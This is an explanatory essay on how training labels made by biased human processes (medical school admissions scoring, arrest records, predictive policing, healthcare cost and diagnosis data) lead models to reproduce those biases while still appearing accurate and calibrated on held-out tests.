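# Training Labels Produced by the Human Process a Model Is Meant to Correct

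## What does it mean to train a model on the judgements it should correct?

Supervised machine learning is the standard way to build a system that predicts or classifies. Developers collect past cases, attach to each one the answer they take to be right, and fit a model to reproduce those answers from the other facts of the case. Very often the answers come from people, as when a police officer makes an arrest, a clinician writes down a diagnosis, or a rater prefers one chatbot reply to another. The organisation that wants the model very often wants it because it thinks those same people are slow, inconsistent or unfair.

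St George's Hospital Medical School in London ran into this problem before most of today's methods existed. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. Assessors doing that screening rejected three-quarters of some 2,500 applicants a year without an interview, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen hoped to save time and get rid of inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how his colleagues chose, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the program's scores tracked theirs. By 1979 the scores had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's gradings, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) that the AI Incident Database reprints. By 1982 the program did all of the initial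 selection.

That figure is also reported as an agreement rate. IEEE Spectrum writes that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time. But Lowry and Macpherson wrote "correlation", as did Younge (1995) in *Figure it out*, a Times Higher Education article on race in university admissions. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It can be very high even when the scorers disagree about a fair number of candidates near the cut-off, so the figure does not mean that the program and the panel made the same decision on nineteen applicants in twenty.

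In November 1986 Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an office where an administrator was running the program. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking him to enter one applicant first as male and Caucasian, then as female and non-Caucasian. The score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the first version would get an interview and the second would be rejected. The 18-point difference fits the penalties that the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, later found. IEEE Spectrum gives them as 15 points for a non-European name and three, on average, for being a woman. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or racial origin.

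Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no prejudice of its own and only carried over what the selectors had been doing. Franglen did get part of what he wanted, since fixed rules removed the assessors' inconsistency by giving the same application the same score every time, but the program kept the prejudice the assessors shared.

The problem was also hard to see from the makeup of the school's student body. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge's explanation is that many non-Caucasian candidates earned the exam grades and got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of Caucasian ones. In effect, an exam that the panel did not mark partly offset the panel's decisions.

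### What the model estimates

Supervised learning automates what Franglen did by hand. Each past case has features, written X, such as age, test results or exam grades. It also has a label, Y, the value recorded as the right answer. In the simplest setting, Y is 1 for "ill" or 0 for "not ill". The model takes X and returns a number q between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares q with Y over many cases and changes the model to shrink the difference.

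It is worth seeing exactly where this procedure ends up. Take all the cases that share the same features, and let p be the fraction of them with Y = 1, so that p = P(Y=1|X). If the penalty for a prediction is the squared difference between q and Y, the average penalty over these cases is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part reflects how unpredictable individual cases are, and no model with these features can reduce it. The second part is zero only when q = p. The logarithmic penalty that most classifiers use also has its minimum at q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training brings the model's prediction close to P(Y=1|X), the chance that the recorded label is 1 given the features.

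What the developers usually want is P(Y\*=1|X), where Y\* is the target: whether the person is in fact ill, or did in fact offend. Y\* appears nowhere in the penalty. Practitioners tend to call Y the "ground truth", and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, describes it as something "that models learn to replicate". Between Y\* and Y stands a labelling process, meaning the people, rules and institutions that produce the label. Let r be the share of true cases that this process records, and f the share of the others that it records by mistake. Both may vary with X. Then

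P(Y=1|X) = r · P(Y\*=1|X) + f · P(Y\*=0|X)

and a perfect learner reproduces the left-hand side, with r and f baked in.

### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. Clinicians record 90% of the ill people in group A and 60% of those in group B. They never record a healthy person as ill, so f = 0. The model's only feature is the group, G.

| | Group A | Group B |
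|---|---|---|
| Truly ill (Y\* = 1) | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as ill (Y = 1) | 180 | 120 |
| Ill but not recorded | 20 | 80 |
| True rate of illness | 20% | 20% |
| Perfect learner's prediction | 18% | 12% |

Groups A and B are equally ill, but the best possible model of the records predicts that A's risk is 1.5 times B's. A hospital that divided 100 follow-up appointments in proportion to these predictions would give 60 to group A and 40 to group B.

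Developers normally check a model on held-out data, cases they set aside before training. Suppose the same clinicians see another 1,000 people from each group, again with 200 ill in each, and their notes list 180 people as ill in the first group and 120 in the second. The model predicted 18% and 12%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Checking each group separately, as a careful fairness audit would, gives the same result, because the predictions match the notes in both groups.

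Suppose a second model predicts a 20% risk for everybody, which is the true risk. Compared with the held-out records, it appears to overstate the risk by two percentage points in group A and eight in group B. Its average squared error is 0.1300, while the model that copies the clinicians has a lower (better) error of 0.1266. Anyone choosing between the two by test score would therefore reject the correct model.

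The test fails because the people who wrote the training labels also wrote the test labels. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying confusion as merging two steps: measurement, where developers choose a recorded quantity to stand for Y\*, and prediction, where they fit a model to that quantity. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because testing the measurement step would require values of Y\*, which the data lack. In the clinic example, the measurement step is the assumption that Y equals Y\*, which nobody wrote down or argued for. This assumption is common in research too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help, and in 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy and the target as equivalent.

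Occasionally researchers have a better set of labels to compare with the usual ones, and can then measure the error in the test. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan came with two outlines of the tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by an automatic tool whose outlines were worse for younger women. They trained a model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older patients, then scored how well its outlines overlapped with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the experts' outlines, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.040. Against the automatic outlines, the same model showed a gap of 0.056, which is 40% larger. They call this a "biased ruler". The flawed labels here came from a machine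 and exaggerated the model's unfairness, whereas the clinicians' records in the example hide it completely. A biased test can therefore overstate or understate unfairness, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

### Noise, bias, gaps and blanks

People use "bad labels" to mean several faults that need different remedies. Random label noise consists of errors unrelated to the features or the group. Suppose that in each group the clinicians missed 20 ill people and mistakenly recorded 20 healthy people as ill. The records would still show 20% in each group, and the model would be right. Random errors do not always cancel out. If clinicians missed a quarter of the ill people in both groups, the records would show 15% in each, which is too low, but the comparison between the groups would still be correct because both rates are too low by the same amount.

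Label bias is a systematic gap between Y and Y\* that depends on the features or the group, as in the 90% and 60% above. More data does not shrink it. With records on 1,000 people, we can estimate group B's recorded rate to within about two percentage points, and with records on a million, to within a tenth of a point, but both estimates centre on 12%. Ten times as many members of group B, seen by the same clinicians, would still yield 12%, so label bias is not a shortage of data on that group.

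Techniques built for label noise do not carry over well to label bias. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out that standard noise-robust methods assume label errors are independent of what is in the image. They also note that earlier work found models robust to noise but sensitive to even modest label bias.

A conceptual gap can exist even when the clerks record Y perfectly, because Y is not the outcome anyone cares about. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this a construct gap and gives the example of using income or promotions to stand in for job skill. It also notes that the gap often occurs alongside biased human judgement, for example because managers decide who gets promoted. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment taken from earlier work on child-welfare screening, in which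 you consider what would still worry you about using a model that predicted the proxy perfectly. Any remaining worries are problems of measurement, which better prediction can't fix.

Labels are selective when an outcome is known only for cases on which a human took a certain action. Suppose a blood test settles the diagnosis, but clinicians order it for only some patients. If the data team drops the untested patients, the model learns only about people the clinicians already suspected were ill. If the team enters the untested patients as "not ill", the missing labels become label bias. The finished spreadsheet would look the same whether clinicians misread the tests of the 80 missing people in group B or nobody tested them.

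Guerdan and colleagues list these faults among five sources of what they call target variable bias. Outcome measurement error, their term for any systematic difference between Y\* and Y, can arise in every task and covers both the clinicians' omissions and the conceptual gap. The other four arise only where the human decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. Intervention effects are the most misleading of these. In a school that tutors pupils at risk of failing, the tutored pupils pass more often, so the pupils who most needed help look safe in the records. Selective labels, as defined above, are also on the list. Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on the person's characteristics, so that a group whom judges seldom released on bail hardly appears in the data on what released defendants went on to do. Confounding arises when the decision-maker acted on something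 that also bears on the outcome but is missing from the dataset, such as a heart trace the doctor looked at. When this happens, standard causal methods cannot fully remove the intervention effects or fill in the missing labels. The five sources compound one another in practice, and Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment in their review that manipulated several at once.

### Labelling as measurement

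Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated a person's answer as a measurement with error in it, and some researchers now apply the same idea to data labelling. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as a true value plus an error, and split the error into parts:

Y = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

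Here μ is the truth about the item, and β is the item's difficulty, which affects every annotator. ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ is temporary noise from tiredness or distraction. The sum is on an underlying scale, and a further function converts it into the probability of a correct label. Subjective tasks have an additional term for each annotator's own settled reading of the item, since two people may disagree about whether a remark is offensive without either making a mistake.

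Chew and colleagues analysed labels for 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and two months later the same four re-judged everyone's answers blind. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, the items accounted for more of the variation than the annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When only answers that an annotator later rejected as their own mistake counted, the annotators accounted for more (1.19, against 0.05 for the items). Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. They call the study a proof of concept, and four annotators on one task is thin evidence for anything general, but it does show that labelling error has a structure, which the word "noise" obscures.

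The method cannot detect errors that all annotators make consistently, because it checks labels against either the annotators' consensus or each annotator's own second look. Suppose every clinician overlooks the same 40% of ill people in group B because all of them learned the same textbook signs from patients in group A. They will agree with one another and stand by their notes two months later, so both measures will show no error. In the equation, a tendency that all annotators share about group B's cases has the same effect on the labels as a different value of μ, and no amount of data on disagreement can separate the two.

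Label bias that follows the features differs from ordinary bad data because the training objective rewards the model for reproducing the error. If a scanner leaves a smudge on some of the images, a model that ignores the smudge will usually do better on the test, so developers who try to raise the score also tend to reduce the error. With the clinic's biased labels, the copying model beat the truthful one by 0.0034, and every routine improvement, whether a larger model, longer training or a more careful choice among candidates by validation score, moves the prediction for group B closer to 12%. Similarly, if Franglen had deleted the 15 points for a non-European name, his program's correlation with the panel would almost certainly have fallen, which would have counted as a fault by the standard he was tuning to.

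## How well do arrests measure crime?

Police departments use models to forecast where crime will happen, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In both cases the target Y\* is offending, which nobody has a full record of. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) note that the courts' scoring tools, known as risk assessment instruments, rely largely on arrest records instead.

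For an offence to become an arrest, someone has to notice it. Then someone has to report it, or officers have to be near enough to see it for themselves, and an officer has to make an arrest. In the notation of the clinic example, the share r of true cases that reaches the records becomes a product:

r = P(police learn of the offence) × P(arrest | police learn of it)

Both factors can differ by place, group and type of offence. Police also arrest innocent people, so f is above zero, but the national arrest datasets don't identify which arrests were wrongful.

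### From offence to arrest

A robbery victim can report the crime, but when one adult sells cannabis to another in a private flat, neither has a reason to complain, so police learn of the sale only if they go looking or somebody informs. Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, relay the argument that people in poor inner-city districts have less private space, so more of their drug use and dealing happens where an officer can see it.

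Much of what researchers know about the reporting of crime to police comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of US households what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) analysed 11,145 violent incidents from the survey. The odds that police heard about a sex offence were less than a quarter of the odds for an otherwise similar aggravated assault. A serious injury nearly tripled the odds that police heard about an incident, while the offender's race made little difference.

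Police observe more in areas with more officers. According to *Race, Crime, and Police Interaction*, even an innocent bystander is more likely to encounter police in an area with more crime, more officers and proactive tactics. Stolzenberg et al. (2020) argue that once somebody has a criminal record, others also monitor them more closely and are more likely to discover their next offence, which reinforces the person's label as a criminal.

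Whether an offence leads to an arrest or a warning can depend on which officer responds. Weisburst estimated how readily individual officers make arrests and found differences between officers who faced comparable crime.

### Drug offences

In the 1980s, US drug arrests rose while drug use fell, according to figures given by Mitchell and Caudy. In a national household survey, the share of people aged 12 and over who had used an illicit drug in the past month fell from 14% in 1979 to 7.7% in 1988. Drug arrests rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to 1,362,000 in 1989, as the federal government pressed police to arrest even minor users. Anyone using arrests as the label would have concluded that drug crime had more than doubled. Over roughly the same years, the Black arrest rate for drugs rose from about 3 times the white rate to 5.5 times.

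Mitchell and Caudy tested whether behaviour could explain such gaps, using a panel of 8,901 young Americans who reported their offences and arrests in repeated interviews between 1997 and 2009. Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to report a drug offence at some point (57.0% against 63.4%) but more likely to report a drug arrest (10.4% against 6.8%). Black respondents also reported more assaults and were about three times as likely to live in inner-city neighbourhoods with gangs, so the raw comparison is weak evidence about what causes the arrest gap.

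Mitchell and Caudy's regression uses repeated observations of each person to estimate how fast the odds of a drug arrest diverge between Black and white respondents as they age. Earlier offending and neighbourhood accounted for about 13% of that divergence. Mitchell and Caudy treat the remaining 87% as evidence of racial bias in enforcement. That inference is somewhat hasty, since the survey did not measure bias, and a yes-or-no variable for "city centre with gangs" captures patrol patterns only crudely. The 87% also refers only to how the gap widens with age, because this kind of regression cannot estimate the initial gap. Still, differences in self-reported offending explain very little of that widening.

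Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, combined a synthetic population of Oakland, California, with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

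They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, on the police's drug records. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, write the predicted crime rate in grid cell n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the cell's constant baseline rate. The sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in that cell, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the predicted rate, where θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how fast it fades. All the inputs are recorded crimes, so a cell where police recorded none gets a low predicted rate however many offences happened there.

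Lum and Isaac used the algorithm to pick target squares for every day of 2011. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across the groups. This disparity appeared before the researchers simulated how new patrols would feed back into the records.

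The Oakland comparison has weaknesses. It applies national survey rates to one city, and it assumes that people commit drug offences where they live. The researchers' own summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016), states the second assumption explicitly. If people travel to a few streets to buy drugs, arrests would cluster there even if policing were even-handed. Such travel probably doesn't explain a factor of 200 by itself, but the data don't show how much of the difference comes from patrols.

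PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime. MacDonald, speaking for the company in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, explained that different officers, or officers in different neighbourhoods, can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) points out that the study involved no PredPol predictions. Some critics also objected that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests, but according to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Lum and Isaac therefore showed what a standard algorithm does with drug records, not what PredPol's customers were getting. PredPol's reason for leaving those records out amounts to agreeing with them about the data.

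### Violent offences

Black people were 14% of the US population in 2019 and 36% of those arrested for serious violent crimes, according to The Sentencing Project. Despite the drug result, criminologists have generally avoided attributing most of this gap to policing, partly because the racial makeup of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in the national survey. Some have called arrests for violence the least biased measure of offending available.

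In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often violent incidents led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender. Police records often describe the offender even when nobody is caught, so the researchers could compare arrest rates by race.

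| Police-recorded offence | Arrest rate, white offender | Arrest rate, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Once police knew about an assault or a robbery, they were more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one, the opposite of the racial gap in drug arrests.

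Most of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but when the two areas are pooled, the arrest rate is 15 points lower for Black offenders. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white one.

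Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why police agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests per offence. Police may put less effort into assaults and robberies with Black victims, or residents who have learned to distrust the police may cooperate less. At least four-fifths of assaults in the data involved a victim and an offender of the same race, so under either explanation the victims whose cases go unsolved are mainly Black. Differences in record-keeping may also explain the pattern. If some agencies fail to log incidents that end without an arrest, their arrest rates will look higher than they are.

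The size of r is what matters for a model. If two men each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that police hear about, the arrest rates above give a recorded risk of about 22% for the man in Nashville and 10% for the man in Memphis. A risk tool trained on data from both cities will learn to score traits common in Memphis as signs of low risk.

Police files, however, contain only incidents that police know about, so the 2021 study could not estimate the first factor in r. In their 2023 study, Fogliato and colleagues used the victim survey to estimate the probability that an incident with given characteristics reaches the police, then counted each police-recorded incident as one divided by that probability. If victims report a quarter of sex offences of a given kind, each recorded one would count as four. The method works only if similar incidents have the same chance of being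 reported in both datasets, which the researchers had to assume because they could not link the records. The survey also contains little information about location, and reporting habits may differ between neighbourhoods.

Of the incidents known to police in this second study, 49% of those with a white offender and 37% of those with a Black offender led to an arrest. With unreported offences included, the estimates fell to 21% and 17%, with standard errors of 7 and 5 points, which are larger than the gap between them. Dividing these estimates by the first two rates suggests that roughly 43% of offences by white offenders and 46% of those by Black offenders were reported to police. After adjustment for the characteristics of the crime, a clear racial difference remained only for robbery, where white offenders were again more likely to be arrested. Arrest rates differed much more by offence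 type, with about one in twenty sex offences leading to an arrest, compared with one in five simple assaults.

### What a risk tool learns from "any arrest"

Drug arrests seem to overstate how much Black people offend relative to white people. Arrests for assault and robbery do not, and they may understate offending in places like Memphis, where most offenders are Black. Lowering Black defendants' scores to offset biased drug enforcement therefore makes sense if the tool predicts drug arrests, but if it predicts arrests for violence, the same adjustment could move the scores further from Y\*. Fogliato and colleagues warned in 2021 about making this kind of correction with arrest data alone.

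Many tools predict arrest for any offence, and most arrests are for minor ones. Vera Institute of Justice's *Emerging Findings* reports that over 80% of US arrests are for low-level offences such as drug violations and disorderly conduct, and under 5% are for serious violent offences. A court that uses such a tool to judge who is dangerous therefore gets a prediction mainly about offences where officers have the most discretion. Predicting each type of crime separately is better, and tools already do this for violence between partners. It doesn't help much with rape, because even a man who is likely to reoffend is unlikely to be arrested.

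Features such as a defendant's prior arrests, a typical input to these tools, have the same problem as the label because they come from the same process. If Stolzenberg et al. are right that police watch people with a record more closely, then the number of prior arrests predicts future arrests partly because it predicts how closely someone is watched. This would count as accuracy when a tool is tested against later arrests.

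The evidence that arrest is a flawed label is much stronger than the evidence on how wrong the resulting risk scores are. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found that most tests for bias in risk tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. They also describe several ways in which biased records could distort the tools, but report that little research has tried to measure the size of the effect. Zilka and colleagues are among the few who have tried, using a method for estimating unobserved offences.

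### Would a human forecaster do better?

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 law review article, Mayson argues that all prediction relies on the past, including predictions by judges and police officers. An algorithm draws on recorded data, while a judge's intuition draws less precisely on anecdotes. If Black people were arrested more often in the past, both will predict more arrests for them in future, so scrapping the algorithm leaves the disparity in place and makes it harder to see.

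Mayson calls the likelihood of arrest a poor proxy for future crime. She argues that where no data fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and no excuse for predicting "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to measure. She also rejects adjusting the outputs to equalise them between races, because nobody can tell whether the adjusted scores are closer to reality without knowing the true offending rates. She is persuasive that a biased tool has to be compared with the judge it would replace, but her claim that human forecasters' subjective predictions are just as unequal is an expectation that needs to be tested.

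The closest example is a field experiment that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 by 500 feet. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and the division's crime analyst chose them on the other days. The officers did not know which had chosen them. The experiment targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report.

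Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest division, for example. They attributed the increase to the algorithm picking places with more crime, since arrests per reported crime were the same or lower. This is consistent with Neil and MacDonald, who found a strong relationship between the places with the most crime and those with the most arrests.

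Each division had thousands of arrests, so the experiment could have detected a large shift in who was arrested across a division. But on algorithm days only 4% to 8% of a division's arrests took place inside the boxes, so the division totals mostly count arrests elsewhere. Inside the boxes in Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests on analyst days (71 of 102) and 76% on algorithm days (158 of 208). With so few arrests, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the data fit both no change and a rise of 15 points. The study did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, where the effect of extra patrols might appear first.

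The experiment also had no days without target maps and no independent measure of offending. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are themselves biased. If the analysts and the algorithm sent officers to the same over-policed streets, the experiment would have found no difference between them. The Markup, which attributes the research to PredPol's founders, summarizes their point as saying that the software was no worse than the human analysts. Mayson would predict this result, and it does not contradict Lum and Isaac, who used drug records. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests or crimes where officers have wide discretion.

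### Predictive policing in 2026

Police still make forecasts about both places and people. Snider, in R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026), calls disciplined place-based forecasting a natural extension of sending patrols to known hot spots, and describes the results of other applications as more mixed. British police are piloting or using AI for tasks that include hotspot prediction, according to SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*. Some newer uses differ greatly from mapping burglaries. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page reported on a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police. The police stop drivers whom they do not suspect of any specific crime but whom the government thinks may be worth searching. The arrest records then include flagged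 drivers who were found with drugs, but not drivers who carried the same drugs and were never flagged.

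## How well do diagnoses and medical costs measure illness?

Hospitals, like police searching cars, mostly find what they look for. Before an illness appears in a medical record, the patient has to seek care, a clinician has to suspect the illness and order the right test, somebody has to read the test correctly, and somebody has to enter a code. As with arrests, the share r of true cases that reaches the records is a product:

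r = P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(read correctly) × P(coded)

Each factor is the probability that an ill person who has passed the earlier steps also passes this one. Modest differences at each step compound. If 90% of the remaining cases in one group and 80% in another pass each of the four steps, the records will contain 66% of the first group's cases and 41% of the second's.

A stroke is a physical event, but hospital data record it as a diagnosis code. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue that a model trained on these codes partly predicts who seeks and receives care. Suppose the model finds more strokes among people who have had a colonoscopy. Colonoscopies don't cause strokes, but somebody who goes for cancer screening will probably also go to hospital when a hand goes numb. Somebody who avoids doctors may stay at home,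 and the model will learn to rate such people as low risk. Both the feature (the colonoscopy) and the label (the stroke code) depend on contact with doctors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models trained on such data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment".

Access to a timely diagnosis is uneven. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage* lists Black and Hispanic people, women, older people on Medicare and people in rural areas as less likely to get a stroke diagnosis in time for treatment. Some late diagnoses still reach the records, so delays are only a rough guide to how many cases the records are missing.

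### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely study these tools in detail, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, scores and label of one widely used algorithm, along with the health records of the patients it scored.

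The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Cost seemed a reasonable label because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

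Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure than White patients with equal scores.

But the algorithm looked fair when the researchers compared its scores with costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The two results are compatible because, for the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such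 as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and doctors' own biases. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

To estimate how the disparity affected the programme, the team simulated a version without it. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

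A better algorithm is unlikely to achieve that, because the swaps used conditions recorded in the same year that the score was supposed to forecast, which no algorithm would have in advance. The team's experiment with other labels is a more realistic guide. They trained three new models in the same way, one each to predict total cost, the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in data they had held back.

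| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, raising it by about 13 percentage points, less than half the 29-point rise in the simulation. The models differed much less in how well they identified costly or sick patients, so a developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little warning of how much the label affected the Black share.

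The doctors who reviewed the referred patients did not correct the shortfall of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw from patients with the same scores would have been 18.3% Black, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made the group 26.9% Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. This one was largely fixable because the hospital and the manufacturer already had a better label than cost.

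The better label, a count of chronic conditions, still depends on diagnosis. If a patient's diabetes goes undetected, the count leaves it out. Black patients in the study had more recorded conditions than White patients (an average of 1.90 against 1.20) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94), so doctors had fewer chances to find anything else. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, then even 26.7% is too low. The 84% figure has the same limitation, since it measures the drop in excess *recorded* conditions. Blood pressure and blood sugar readings depend less on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

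### When "untested" becomes "healthy"

Many models of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use a definition based on laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as not having sepsis. Developers accept this because tested patients can be a small fraction of those who arrive for care.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how unequal testing affects a model. The paper uses "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, which could be harmless if one group is healthier. Undertesting means that people at equal risk have different chances of getting a test. If the test is accurate and the decision to order it depends only on the patient's features and group, f is zero and r is the testing rate for similar patients. A model trained on the records cannot separate clinicians' testing habits from the risk of disease.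 If clinicians then use its predictions to decide whom to test, they will order even fewer tests for the group they already undertested, and that group will look even healthier in the next round of data.

Chang and colleagues asked when this makes a model work less well for one group than another. They used proofs and simulations, and in the simulations they knew which patients were really ill. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also compared the scores of ill patients in each group with those of healthy patients in the other.

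If the groups have the same features and the same risks, undertesting creates no gap, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. If one group has a higher overall risk, undertesting that group creates a gap, which widens as clinicians require stronger signs before ordering a test. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect because that group had few cases to miss. The difference in AUC stayed at or below 0.01 even when nearly all of those cases were missing from the records. Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups and the testing rule did not account for the difference. For example, women having a heart attack may show different symptoms from men, so a rule based on men's symptoms can miss women who are very ill.

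These results measure how well models rank patients, so a small gap in AUC can come with a lot of harm. A model that predicts half of each patient's true risk still ranks patients perfectly. But if a hospital uses that model to treat only patients above a 10% risk, it will turn away people whose true risk is 19%.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared lab testing of Black and White patients during emergency visits at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor, in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. White patients were nine years older on average, so the researchers matched each Black patient with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (the urgency rating given on arrival). Matching reduced the gap from 9.1 percentage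 points to 1.7. The gaps for metabolic panels and blood cultures were similarly small, but Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test for heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%).

In the matched Boston visits, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture. The gap is 0.8 percentage points, but it means Black patients were about 8% less likely to be tested. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, a label based on positive cultures would understate Black patients' infections by about 8%. The true figure could be lower, because doctors presumably skip the tests they think least likely to find anything. It could be higher if the triage scores understate how sick Black patients are, although the researchers got similar results when they matched visits without using the scores.

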